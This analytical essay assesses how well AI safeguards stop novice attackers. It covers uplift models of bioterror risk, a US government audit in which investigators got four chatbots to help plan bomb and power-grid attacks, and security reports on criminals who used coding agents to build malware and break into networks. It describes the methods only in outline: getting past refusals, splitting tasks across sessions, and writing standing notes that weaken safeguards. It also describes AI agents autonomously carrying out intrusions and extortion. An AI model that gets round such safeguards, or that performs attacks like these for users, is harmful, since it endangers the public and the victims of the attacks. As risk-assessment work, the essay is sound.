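Clymer and colleagues define a novice as a person with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts once the novice has spent more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer defends against novices with refusal training, classifier guards on inputs and outputs, identity checks and account bans. It also pays for reported jailbreaks and updates its defences every 24 hours.

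Experts write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of the route to harm, and keep it from the team that builds the safeguards. Red-teamers then try to get the model to answer them. They may reword a request, split it into parts or start with the easiest requests. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. Each red-teamer's results are plotted as a curve of the number of requests answered against the time spent.

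Testers who kept losing their accounts would have less time to look for jailbreaks, so the developer lets them continue, tells them when it would have banned them, and adds a time penalty. A second team sets the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account. Experts then adjust the figure for illegal methods that testers can't use.

In the test, the developer also updates its defences every 24 hours or after every three successful answers, whichever comes first. This reflects the pace of a novice, who might have use for only three answers a day. Without the updates, a tester with a universal jailbreak could answer the whole set in one sitting, before the defences had time to adapt.

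### From effort to harm

The uplift model combines the testers' results with estimates from experts and capability tests.

| Quantity | Meaning | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | Expected number of attempts, here per year | Threat experts |
| $f(t)$ | How the attackers divide by the time $t$ they spend before stopping | Threat experts |
| $D$ | Expected harm from one successful attempt | Threat experts |
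| $p_{none}(t)$ | Chance of success after time $t$ without the assistant | Threat experts |
| $p_{pre}(t)$ | The same chance with an unguarded assistant | Capability tests and experts |
| $Q$ | Requests a novice makes per week with an unguarded assistant | Capability tests and experts |
| $E(r)$ | Extra time needed to get $r$ requests past the safeguards | Red-teamers |

The expected harm in a year is

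$$R = a \times D \times \int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

For each length of time, the integral multiplies the share of attackers who stop then by their chance of having succeeded, and adds up the results. The assistant's uplift is the expected harm with the guarded assistant minus the expected harm with no assistant.

To find the chance of success with safeguards, Clymer and colleagues shift the unguarded curve to the right:

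$$p_{post}\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{pre}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

Without safeguards, an attacker who makes $Q$ requests a week needs $r/Q$ weeks to make $r$ requests. Safeguards add $E(r)$ weeks to the time he needs to get equally far, and he then has the same chance of success he would have had at $r/Q$ weeks without them. In this model, safeguards delay success but never make it impossible, and they reduce harm because some attackers give up before they succeed.

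### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that 16 people attempt an attack each year and that each success kills 100 people. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates that about half of attackers keep going for each doubling of the time. Eight of the 16 therefore give up after six weeks, four after 12, two after 24 and the last two after 48. All the other numbers in the example are invented.

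Each attacker works 30 hours a week and has five questions a week for the assistant, or one for every six hours of work. The testers needed five hours to get each answer past the filters. The developer would also have banned them after every fifth answer, and opening a new account takes five hours, which adds one hour per answer. Safeguards therefore increase the time per question from six hours to 12 and double the length of the project.

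| When the attacker stops | Attempts per year | Chance of success, no assistant | Chance with unguarded assistant | Chance with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 8 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 12 weeks | 4 | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| 24 weeks | 2 | 1% | 10% | 4% |
| 48 weeks | 2 | 4% | 20% | 10% |
| **Expected successes per year** | | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.32 |
| **Expected deaths per year** | | 10 | 84 | 32 |

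Each chance in the last column equals the unguarded chance for half as much time. An attacker who stops after 24 weeks has made only as much progress as an unhindered attacker makes in 12, so his chance of success is 4% instead of 10%. The unguarded assistant adds 74 expected deaths a year and the guarded one adds 22, so the safeguards prevent 52. The guarded assistant would pass if the developer had set a threshold of 25 additional deaths a year, but fail at a threshold of 20.

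If safeguards made everything take four times as long, the chances would fall to those in the "no assistant" column. With even stronger safeguards, the formula would give an attacker lower chances with the assistant than without it, because Clymer and colleagues assume that he keeps making the same requests however long they take. A sensible attacker would stop using the assistant, so an assessor should treat the "no assistant" figures as a minimum.

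### The same attackers with a developer API

Clymer and colleagues discuss safeguards for developer-hosted assistants but do not compare a chat app with an API. Their formula can still show what would change if the same 16 people had API access.

| Quantity | Change from product to API | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts, persistence and harm per success | None | The attackers and their aims are the same |
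| Chance of success without the assistant | None | It does not depend on the assistant |
| Chance with an unguarded assistant | Perhaps a little higher | Attackers can connect other software, but a novice still can't spot a wrong answer |
| Requests per week | Little for a weapon, very large for scam messages | Laboratory work sets the pace for a weapon, but little except typing speed limits the number of messages |
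| Time to get past safeguards | Down through automation, up through bans | A program can try many wordings, and each failure can raise suspicion |

Suppose a program cuts the search for a working prompt from five hours per answer to one. Bans still add an hour, so each question takes eight hours instead of 12. If the chance of success rises evenly between the points in the table, expected deaths increase from 32 to 58 a year. The assistant now adds 48 deaths instead of 22, although its filters have not changed.

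But the program also produces many failed attempts, which a provider can detect. If the provider bans the attacker after every answer instead of every fifth, he loses five hours per answer to bans, each question takes 12 hours again, and he gains nothing from using the API. If he reaches the model through another company's app, where he can open a new account in a few minutes, bans lose him almost no time and expected deaths rise to about 69. Much of the danger from API access in this example therefore depends on how quickly a banned user can return, which OpenAI leaves to the developer of each app.

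Clymer and colleagues' imaginary developer checks identities with a service such as login.gov, the US government's sign-in system. Banned users could return much more easily to a chatbot that accepts any email address, so its safety case would have to depend almost entirely on the filters.

### When someone publishes a jailbreak

The uplift model treats attempts as independent, but one person can post a universal jailbreak that removes most of the effort for everyone. If that happened in the example and nobody fixed it, expected deaths would rise from 32 a year towards 84.

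Clymer and colleagues simulate a deployment in which people start attempts at random times and the safeguards suddenly fail. Each attacker keeps the progress he has made and then advances as fast as he would with an unguarded assistant. In their example, an attacker who has worked against the safeguards for 24 weeks has a 4% chance of success. If a jailbreak appears that day, he needs 12 more weeks to reach 10%, instead of 24. Their published pseudocode appears to count the earlier progress twice, which would overstate the risk.

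The risk rises gradually because attackers still have weeks or months of work to do. In Clymer and colleagues' simulation, the risk took three months to pass the threshold. They therefore allow the developer one month to repair the safeguards or, if it can't, to restrict access to the assistant. The developer keeps its red team working after release to learn about new jailbreaks in time, and the team may search social media and buy jailbreaks on black markets.

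This is a reasonable answer for slow attacks, though the three-month figure comes from example settings, not data. Clymer and colleagues concede that a month would be too long if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave such attacks as an open problem. They also assume that a published jailbreak does not change how many people try or when. That seems doubtful, since news of a working jailbreak could bring back people who had given up.

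Anthropic has a similar deadline. If it learns of a change that could materially weaken its argument for the ASL-3 safeguards, the officer responsible for its scaling policy must investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. The deadline helps only if the company notices the problem. Anthropic's biological filters did not run on its contractors' conversations for almost a year. That lapse is a reason for caution about the safety case's last claim, that safeguards will stay in place. Clymer and colleagues support the claim with the developer's commitments and a judgement that no outsider is likely to be both able and motivated to remove the safeguards, but they do not consider that the developer might leave them off by mistake.

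### Testers who stand in for novices

Clymer and colleagues deliberately choose testers who get past safeguards for a living, even though the attacker in the threat model is a novice. If the testers are better than novices at finding jailbreaks, they will take less time, and the estimated risk will be too high rather than too low.

Several rules serve this purpose. The developer hires testers with a record of evading safeguards, pays them a bonus for success and replaces those who do much worse than their colleagues. Testers must not own shares in the company, because they would profit from a release. They also see the score of each answer and can try again after a few minutes, while a real novice may discover that an answer was wrong only after weeks of work have failed.

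The reasoning holds for a novice who looks for his own jailbreak, but it is weaker for one who copies a published jailbreak, because his effort depends on the skill of the best person willing to publish one rather than on his own. Clymer and colleagues require testers to be more competent than novices on average, but a product with hundreds of millions of users will attract some exceptional people. A small hired team could easily have lacked anyone as good as the four people who completed Anthropic's public challenge, and its results would then have made the filter look stronger than it was.

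To address this, the safety case includes a public bug bounty for jailbreaks and lets testers use any they find online. These measures miss jailbreaks that people keep to themselves, as do Anthropic's bounty and monitoring.

The formula also combines measurements of different people. The chance of success with an unguarded assistant may come from a trial with students or contractors, while the time to get past the safeguards comes from professional jailbreakers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that the results of uplift trials are sensitive to who takes part and what resources they have. The formula's attacker knows little biology but gets past safeguards as quickly as a professional, and nobody has tested such a person. This combination is acceptable in a deliberately pessimistic estimate, but less so in a prediction.

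Assessments can also be too pessimistic. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations can "cry wolf" and burden companies for no benefit. If assessors choose a pessimistic value for every uncertain number, the total may be a poor estimate of the actual risk.

### Starting from the number of people who could attack

Righetti's report for GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, begins with the world's population and not with a safeguard. It concerns "lone wolf" attacks, in which one to five people make a virus and cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. Righetti multiplies six quantities to get the expected deaths per year:

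1. The number of people with a given level of education and enough money for the equipment
2. The share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory
3. The share who could also manage it in the real world, where they would have to obtain materials and avoid the police
4. The share who would try in a given year
5. The chance that a release becomes an epidemic
6. The number of deaths if it does

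Righetti makes separate estimates for about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 200 million others. He then supposes that a trial found AI enabled an extra 10% of the science graduates to make an influenza virus, and that AI could also help them write satisfactory attack plans. The share of these graduates able to make a virus would rise from 1% to 11%, and he raises the share for people with doctorates from 20% to 40%.

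In this scenario, the yearly chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000. This result depends on the scenario's assumptions, and the laboratory trial with mid-2025 models found no gain of that kind. Still, the scenario shows why assessors pay so much attention to novices. By Righetti's central estimates, science graduates make up about a third of the people both able and willing to make a virus today, before excluding those whom real-world obstacles would stop. With AI, they make up about 70%, partly because he assumes that twice as many graduates would try.

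Most direct evidence about persistence comes from other crimes. Righetti used case studies of bomb plots, a dataset on how lone attackers prepare, and a survey of experts and skilled forecasters. As a rough check, he also looked at how long people keep to diets, gym memberships and New Year's resolutions. He estimates that about 32% of attackers who put in at least a month would continue for three months, and 8% for a year. An AI system could therefore raise the number of successes substantially only if it helped people who give up early. The same pattern helps explain why delay works in Clymer and colleagues' model, since about half of the attackers who would otherwise have lasted long enough give up when a safeguard doubles the time needed.

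Righetti's figures describe a world without further safeguards and don't distinguish between an app and an API. The two methods therefore complement each other fairly well. Righetti estimates how many people try, how long they keep trying and how much harm they do. Clymer and colleagues leave all three estimates to experts, but they provide a way to subtract the effect of the safeguards.

### Whether rare attacks can support a number

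No lone attacker has caused an epidemic in this way, so nobody can check these estimates against past cases. Righetti's central figures imply fewer than three attempts a year worldwide. He rates the evidence as low for how many people could make a virus, how many would try and how likely a release is to spread. In the AI scenario, he puts the yearly chance of an epidemic at between 0.15% and 13%, and the lower end equals his central estimate for today.

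Because data are lacking, Righetti states every assumption, gives ranges and lets readers change the numbers in an online calculator. Six experts and five forecasters made their own estimates. Their median estimate of the yearly chance rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, and of expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the reviewers worked with his report and its six quantities. Righetti acknowledges that experts using similar models have reached very different conclusions about nuclear terrorism.

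Anthropic declined to produce such a number for its ASL-3 safeguards. It argued that nobody had yet shown from experience that AI helps people obtain these weapons, and that there were no solid real-world statistics to calculate the risk from, so it settled for the qualitative standard of "significant obstacles".

Clymer and colleagues accept that theirs is a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but think that an uncertain model is generally better than none. Righetti similarly argues that people will have to make high-stakes decisions about AI whether or not the uncertainty can be reduced.

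Anthropic's objection is much stronger against some uses of these models than others. In the invented example, the safeguards prevent 70% of the deaths that the unguarded assistant would add. That percentage stays the same if there are two attempts a year instead of 16, or if each success kills a million people instead of 100, because either change scales every total by the same factor. A developer could therefore use the model to compare two filters, or a product with an API, without knowing the number of attempts or the deaths per success. The developer would still need good estimates of how persistent attackers are and how likely they are to succeed.

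A claim that the risk is below a fixed threshold needs all of these quantities, so the lack of data is a serious problem for it. The example safety case cites only "expert assessment" as evidence for the uplift model's assumptions and expert-set numbers. Anthropic is right that this can't support a confident figure for expected deaths. But it has used numbers for narrower questions, including a limit on how much Claude may improve a novice's plan and a forecast of how often a public jailbreak would be available. It could also publish an estimated range for how long its safeguards delay an attacker, without estimating the number of attackers.

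## The US government's covert test of four chatbots

Developers run or pay for most tests of their own safeguards, so they usually know who the testers are. In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's audit office, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. Its investigators posed as ordinary users and asked for help planning attacks in the United States. Each chatbot gave them usable information in under 12 hours. GAO published the results in *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-108814), dated 16 October 2026 and released on 18 November.

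The evidence supports the claim that persistent testers with ordinary accounts got past the safeguards of four of the most used AI products. Maggie Hassan, the Democratic senator who requested the study, went further, saying that a terrorist could now "walk away with a concrete playbook" in less than 12 hours, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). GAO did not establish how well an unskilled person would have done, or how far its investigators would have got with a search engine instead.

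### Four tests in two scenarios

GAO chose the four platforms using survey and web traffic data (MeriTalk, *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, 2026). Its internal experts helped choose two scenarios, one in which an attacker wants to kill many people with a bomb and one in which an attacker wants to damage the economy by attacking the power grid. GAO randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario. It hid the platforms' names, so readers can't tell which company's product produced which plan, and withheld the prompts and the methods that got past the safeguards.

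GAO used the consumer versions available that spring, which Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. The test therefore covered the product interface, and investigators did not need the automation or extra settings of a developer API.

| | Explosives scenario | Power grid scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms | Two | Two |
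| Refusals | Both refused at first, then gave the information | One refused to explain how to get materials, then did so |
| Later safeguards | One platform apparently suspended the account after testing | Both removed some information they had already given |
| Expert opinion | The device would detonate | The attack would have an effect |
| Errors | Apparently, a date that did not match any scheduled event | Wrongly placed roads on a map, and a physical barrier the plan overlooked |

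### Whether the plans would have worked

GAO checked the information through research, surveillance, site visits and interviews with experts. Kevin Walsh, its director of IT and cybersecurity audits, told Cybernews that investigators showed instructions for an explosive to a bomb squad commander, who confirmed that it would detonate (*Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*, 2026).

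GAO called the plans "largely viable", meaning that the information could help someone plan an attack, not that the attack would succeed. Investigators did not test every instruction and changed some checks for safety reasons, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026).

Walsh also told Cybernews that the two explosives platforms were completely "free of hallucinations", meaning they had not made anything up. This is hard to reconcile with the wrong date, which was presumably in one of the explosives plans, since only those named exact dates. Walsh may have been referring only to the instructions for the device.

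An unskilled attacker could discover a wrong date by looking up the event, and a misplaced road by going there. He would find it much harder to notice a mistake in the technical instructions, but the bomb squad commander approved those. In biology, a model's mistakes give some protection against novices, who can't recognise them. That protection seems to have been weaker here, though the evidence comes from only two plans.

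### Safeguards that acted after the answer

All four chatbots resisted to some extent, but the investigators overcame refusals with what GAO calls common techniques. GAO had already warned in December 2025 that attackers have many techniques that work against generative AI.

Both platforms in the grid scenario later removed information they had provided, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. By then the investigators had received it, and a real attacker could have copied it. GAO couldn't determine whether the removals were a safety measure or a technical error.

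One company suspended an investigator's account only after testing had ended. IBTimes UK reports that this company was not one of the two that removed parts of the chat history, so it must have been one of the two tested in the explosives scenario. The other company in that scenario seems to have relied on refusals alone.

These delays matter more for conventional attacks than for the biological ones that Anthropic and OpenAI have studied most closely. Both companies expect a novice making a biological weapon to need help for weeks or months, which gives them time to notice and close the account. GAO's investigators needed less than 12 hours of testing on each platform, so a ban the next day would have come after they already had what they wanted.

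A late ban could still help if staff also read the conversation and alerted the police. Walsh told Cybernews that AI can't go to the store for the user. The attacker would have to gather materials and carry out the plan, so the police might have time to stop him.

The companies didn't know about the test, so it gives unusual evidence about enforcement in ordinary use. Clymer and colleagues' imaginary developer only simulates bans, and OpenAI tested its review process on conversations from red-teamers. GAO's investigators faced the same enforcement as any customer, and no company stopped them in time. One test per platform can't show how often enforcement works, but the results are a good reason to doubt that companies will reliably act within hours.

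### No comparison with web search

Anthropic objected that GAO had not measured how much its investigators could have done without a chatbot, and so had not measured uplift. GAO accepted that such a comparison would have value, but replied that it had not set out to measure whether AI made planning faster.

CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) quotes GAO as writing that AI had taken hours to complete plans that "could have taken weeks or months". In the same passage, GAO acknowledged that the details were not novel and that many were available on the internet, but it added that the platforms could suggest ideas or methods that basic research would not readily turn up.

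The speed claim could be the most important one in the study. By Righetti's estimates of how soon attackers give up, a tool that cut the whole project from months to hours would let many more people finish. But GAO timed only the planning, and only with AI. People planned bombings before chatbots existed, and GAO did not test how far someone could get in 12 hours of planning the same attacks with a search engine.

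GAO could have added a comparison group without much difficulty by giving some investigators only web search and asking the same experts to grade all the plans without knowing who had used AI. Anthropic included such a group in its planning trial for biological weapons, and the people with Claude did much better. The gap might be smaller for conventional explosives because more of the information is public, or larger because the models make fewer serious mistakes, and GAO's results are compatible with either.

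Anthropic's objection doesn't affect GAO's other finding, that the safeguards failed. The companies designed their products to refuse this kind of help, but the products gave it. Even if a search engine would have helped an attacker just as much, the result would still suggest that the same safeguards might fail on a subject where the model helps more than a search engine does.

### Few trials and unequal tasks

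Anthropic also disputed any comparison between the platforms, because GAO had not tested them all with the same scenario. GAO agreed, and also agreed that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that the results described only one point in time.

A single trial can show that a safeguard can be beaten, but not how often it fails. A second investigator might have needed 40 hours with the same chatbot, or given up. GAO therefore tested what Goldstein and Sastry call plausibility. Still, four successes in four attempts suggest that failure is not rare, at least when testers are this persistent.

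Anthropic said it could not verify the findings, according to the Associated Press story in WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026). The company did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by lying about the purpose of a request. It asked GAO for more detail so it could reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards. The request seems reasonable, since GAO can share its prompts privately without exposing them to attackers.

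### OpenAI's 325 responses

OpenAI had enough detail about the test to review 325 of ChatGPT's responses, and it found three that fell short of its policies. Walsh described to FedScoop a discussion of more than 300 prompts with a company he did not name. The company's representatives said that about a third of the answers were benign, a third were refusals and a third steered the user toward something less harmful. The company appears to have been OpenAI, since the number of prompts is consistent with the 325 responses it reviewed.

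By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT broke its rules in fewer than one response in a hundred. That rate would be excellent as a measure of how the product treats the average request, but it is much less reassuring about an attacker, who can ignore failed attempts and keep the few answers he needs. If all 325 responses came within the 12 hours, the investigators received one about every two minutes, which a person can manage by typing.

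OpenAI judged individual responses, whereas GAO judged the plan that investigators assembled at the end. Some of the benign answers may have contributed to that plan even though no policy would have blocked them individually, so a low number of violations doesn't prove that ChatGPT contributed little.

A viable plan also doesn't prove that ChatGPT contributed most of it. The investigators also used outside sources and their own experience, and OpenAI complained that GAO had not consistently separated these from ChatGPT's contribution. GAO pointed to further information in its methodology and maintained that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information someone could use in an attack. This supports the finding about ChatGPT's safeguards, but it doesn't show how much of the plan came from the chatbot. Hassan's image of a terrorist leaving with a finished playbook is accurate only if ChatGPT supplied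 nearly all of the plan.

### Newer models

All four companies said their products had improved since the test. Google said GAO had used earlier models; its policy already forbids users from seeking help with dangerous activities. Anthropic described protections it had added since the test. SpaceXAI said it had improved its models' training and its moderation so that Grok would refuse harmful requests even when users hid their intent.

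OpenAI reran the requests behind the 325 responses on GPT-6 Astra, which refused the prompts that had produced the three violations and generally gave more refusals and safer alternatives. GAO did not independently verify these results.

The rerun shows that the old prompts work less well on the new model. It doesn't show that the investigators would have failed with that model. They responded to each refusal by trying something else, and someone using Astra would see different refusals and adapt to those. GAO would need to give investigators another 12 hours, this time with Astra, to find out whether they would have succeeded.

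The companies are right that the study tested older models, but the same is true of almost any published test. GAO tested in the spring and published in November, by which time OpenAI and Anthropic had released newer models. An assessor should treat the study as evidence about the products people were using in spring 2026, and ask the companies for equally realistic tests of the current ones.

### Different moderation for different accounts

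SpaceXAI disclosed that it does not moderate all Grok users in the same way. GAO had used paid accounts based in the United States, which the company said have a lower risk profile than free or foreign accounts. SpaceXAI, Grok's developer, was called xAI when SpaceX acquired it in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits* (2026).

There are some good reasons to treat a paying customer as less risky. A payment usually leaves a record of who made it, and someone whose account is closed has to pay again to return. This makes requiring payment useful against people who open hundreds of accounts to send spam.

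It is less useful against the attackers in GAO's scenarios. A person planning violence in an American city is quite likely to live in the United States and needs only one account. Under SpaceXAI's approach, a subscription could put him among the customers the company worries about least. OpenAI's stricter setting for Astra seems better suited because it applies to accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk.

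SpaceXAI's policy also means that results from one kind of account may not apply to others. Investigators with free or foreign accounts might have met stricter moderation on Grok. A company or regulator that tested only free accounts could miss looser moderation for subscribers. An assessor should therefore record the model version, the type of account, the country and whether the user paid.

### How closely the investigators resembled an unskilled attacker

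GAO's investigators had the same access as an unskilled attacker but were probably more skilled. They were professional auditors, and internal experts had helped choose their scenarios. They could use their experience to decide what to ask next, recognise a useful answer and fill gaps from other sources. GAO acknowledges that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

GAO's figure of 12 hours can therefore be read, like the results from Clymer and colleagues' expert testers, as a pessimistic estimate of the risk from novices. It is a fair warning about what a capable person can do with a consumer account, but a beginner would probably need longer.

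A beginner has some ways to make up for his inexperience. The investigators used common techniques, so he might find them online. He could also spend much longer than 12 hours, unless the company closed his account first. The study would have been more informative if GAO had included people with no experience of chatbots or security and watched where they got stuck.

GAO's results aren't evidence that an attacker could get past the biological filters just as quickly. The test covered explosives and physical attacks on the grid, which Anthropic's ASL-3 classifiers don't cover. The few people who completed Anthropic's public challenge on chemical weapons needed far longer than 12 hours, though the two tests set different tasks and judged success differently, so the times aren't strictly comparable.

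### Defences outside the chatbot

Homeland Security News Wire describes chatbot safeguards as a weak first lock, and argues that how much their failure matters depends on the defences behind them, most of which are unfinished. Anderljung and Hazell similarly hold that society can also interrupt misuse after a person has gained a capability. For example, shops may report suspicious purchases, and police may hear about a plot from someone who knows the attacker. These later defences work whether the plan came from a chatbot or a website, but they have less time to work if AI makes planning faster.

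GAO made no recommendations because it was reviewing private companies' products rather than a government programme. Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the new Congress, plans an early hearing on AI safety. She wants stronger safeguards before companies release a model, regular updates afterwards, and reports to the police about illegal activity. Tests before release could find models that comply too easily with dangerous requests, but they would not show whether a company notices a dangerous conversation before the user has finished. Somebody would have to repeat GAO's covert test on products already in use to find that out.

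## Low-skilled cybercriminals and coding assistants

GAO's investigators only posed as attackers, but researchers have been able to read some real cybercriminals' conversations with coding assistants because the criminals left them accessible. A coding assistant is an AI product that writes software from instructions in ordinary language. Newer ones, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, are agents that can also run a program, read the error messages and try again.

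These records suggest that a person who can't program can now get working criminal software from such a product. It is less clear that they can keep the software running or do much harm with it.

### Logs on exposed machines

In August 2026 Cisco Talos, the networking company's security research group, published a study of records of criminals' AI use. Coding assistants log the user's requests on the computer where they run. Talos collected logs from machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, and on some of them it also found instruction files, finished tools and stolen data. The criminals had exposed this material online through their own security mistakes, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

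The logs are unusually direct evidence, since their writers didn't expect anyone to study them. But Talos calls its sample a "significant corpus" without saying how many logs or people it includes, so the study can't show how common any behaviour is. The sample favours people who carelessly left their files open, and they may be less competent than criminals in general. It also includes some people who were probably doing legitimate security work. When someone mentioned a client, Talos often couldn't tell whether the client existed.

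Talos found that safeguards gave little protection in any of the assistants people used, and that most users got past refusals without sophisticated techniques. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that he had hoped for more protection, but that the models also have to help people who look for software flaws for a living.

The other main finding was that results depended largely on the user's existing skill. Skilled users built systems that found unknown flaws or broke into networks with almost no human involvement. Unskilled users got tools that technically worked but did little, and could hardly improve them.

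### Nearly 2,000 televisions

One novice wanted to run distributed denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with traffic from many devices until it stops responding. Judging by the questions in the log, the novice hardly understood the code. The assistant accepted an innocent explanation and wrote the basic tools. It objected only after large numbers of devices started to connect, and then did so repeatedly.

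The devices included Android TVs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* describes the operator as "eventually controlling" nearly 2,000 of them, which suggests that AI helped a beginner build the whole network. Talos, however, writes that the operator "seemed to already control" them. If so, the assistant supplied software for commanding devices that the operator had acquired in some other way, which Talos doesn't explain. Talos also reports no attack on a real target, and says only that the operator could start to make money from attacks if the model kept fulfilling requests.

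The safeguards took effect late, as they did in GAO's test, but here the delay did less damage. Someone who can't read the code has to go back to the assistant whenever the software breaks, and once the assistant began to object, the operator had to argue for each further change. Because non-programmers depend on the assistant in this way, the provider has more chances to stop them. Anthropic expects the same to be true of novice weapon makers.

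### Knowing the business but not the code

Computing skill and expertise in the field of the attack usually go together in cybercrime, but some people in Talos's study had only one of them.

One man who ran a bulk email operation understood how email companies limit suspicious senders and what makes a list of addresses valuable. He left nearly all the programming to the assistant, sometimes with an instruction as short as "u do it". The assistant built him a platform that could send real messages to tens of millions of old addresses to find out which still worked. Talos rates him as an intermediate-to-advanced mail operator but at best an intermediate developer.

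The platform kept failing. Throughout the period the logs cover, its messages lacked a valid digital signature, which email companies use to verify a sender, and Gmail eventually began to restrict them. The assistant spent a substantial share of its time on faults that its own earlier changes had caused. But the man often noticed when something was wrong. He questioned a report that all 2,050 messages had arrived, because he knew the business well enough to find that implausible. The biology novices in the uplift trials mostly lacked the background knowledge to catch errors this way.

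A French-speaking operator turned public research on React2Shell, a serious flaw in software behind many websites, into an automated system for stealing passwords and access keys. The target list had 9,180 hosts, and the stolen files appear to come from 54 of them, or about one in 170. That rate can be worthwhile when a program tries the hosts, though it would be poor for a person trying each one by hand. In this case Talos found the operator's instructions to the assistant and the results, but no conversations, so it is hard to know how much the operator contributed. Some of the system's features didn't work as described.

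Users without either kind of knowledge did worse. One asked an assistant to find critical flaws of every type at once, hoping to collect the rewards companies pay for reporting them. When the results disappointed him, he told it to "be creative" without suggesting where to look. Talos expects most reports from such users to be of low value.

The study also warns against crediting AI with everything on a criminal's computer. A Turkish-speaking operator had up to 582 hijacked machines mining cryptocurrency at once, and used AI throughout the servers that ran his other projects. But the conversations Talos recovered don't directly connect AI to the mining software.

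### The ransomware seller

An earlier case seems to contradict Talos's finding about skill. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for unlocking them. Some developers sell it as a kit to customers who carry out the attacks. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a UK-based seller who had advertised such kits on criminal forums since at least January 2025. The basic ransomware cost $400, a version with a control panel $800, and a tool for hiding programs from security software $1,200.

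Anthropic found the malware capable, but thought its seller depended almost completely on Claude. The seller didn't appear able, without help, to write the encryption or fix problems with the more complex parts. If that is right, a person with little technical skill produced malware that once took years of training to write.

Part of the explanation may be that the seller didn't have to carry out the attacks. According to Axios, the Talos study found that novices struggled to get beyond making the tools for an attack. Someone who sells kits can leave breaking into networks and collecting ransoms to the buyers. The seller also developed the product in stages, with Claude's help at each one, and knew how to advertise on criminal forums.

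The evidence is also weaker than the description suggests. Anthropic inferred the seller's dependence on Claude from how the seller used it, but someone who asks for help with everything may just be saving time. Anthropic lists prices but no sales or victims. People who couldn't program could already buy ransomware kits, since they are the market this seller was trying to reach. Claude seems to have turned a potential buyer of these kits into a seller.

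Another case in the same report is better evidence that an assistant can replace programming skill. North Korean workers used false identities to get remote jobs at technology companies and earn money for their government's weapons programmes. According to Anthropic, they appeared unable to write basic code or correspond professionally without Claude, although earlier workers in such schemes had needed years of training. They still passed technical interviews and kept their jobs. Keeping a job is a harder test of skill than advertising on a forum, because an employer sees the work every day.

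### Replacing skill or replacing labour

In September 2026, about a month after the Talos study, Anthropic drew nearly the opposite conclusion from its own investigations. One of its headings reads "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers".

Its best example is a single French-speaking activist who attacked political parties, media organisations and their suppliers in Europe. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the activist had broken into at least 14. The activist also built a search engine that combined the stolen records with other leaked data, so that people linked to a political movement could be looked up by name. Anthropic argues that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier.

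This shows that one person can now do the work of a team, but not that someone unskilled can. The activist built a specialised scanning tool and, with Claude's help, a way to exploit a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software. Another group in the report included two computer science students, one of whom had interned at a security company. These people probably knew what to ask for and could recognise a useful result.

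The two organisations also selected their cases differently. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel operations it had found, which it says are not typical, so its cases will tend to make attackers look more capable than they usually are. Talos's will tend to do the opposite, because it studied people who had failed to protect their own files. Neither had a comparison group working without AI. Talos has the more relevant evidence on what a novice can do, because it describes several novices and what went wrong for them. The limit it found on novices' abilities could well rise, though, since much of their trouble came from the assistants' errors, and newer models make fewer errors.

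### A product that works like an API

Coding agents don't fit the usual distinction between the product interface and the developer API. A user can subscribe to one, describe a goal in ordinary language and leave it to work for hours.

A Chinese-speaking operator in Talos's study held two very long sessions with an assistant, which took more than 4,200 actions in total, mostly computer commands. The operator usually supplied only the goal, some login details or an occasional hint. The assistant found a way to watch recordings from surveillance cameras without an account, then wrote a program to play them. It also tried and failed to take over one of the servers.

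Anthropic reports that in a 2025 extortion case, a criminal used Claude Code to scan for vulnerable networks, break into them, copy confidential data and work out how much each victim could pay. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including hospitals and emergency services. Claude made some of the tactical decisions, although the criminal had written down preferred methods for it to follow.

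Those written preferences also make the products resemble an API. Coding agents can read a file of standing instructions at the start of each session, so the user doesn't have to explain the project again. The French-speaking operator's assistant also had a list of 121 kinds of command that it could run without asking permission. A developer using an API would set some of this through the system instructions, but users of these products can do it by writing a note. Some criminals used their notes to weaken the safeguards in every later session.

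A provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic can still see the requests and the returned results, and it can close the account. But the commands run on a computer the user controls, where the provider can't restrict what is installed or undo what has happened.

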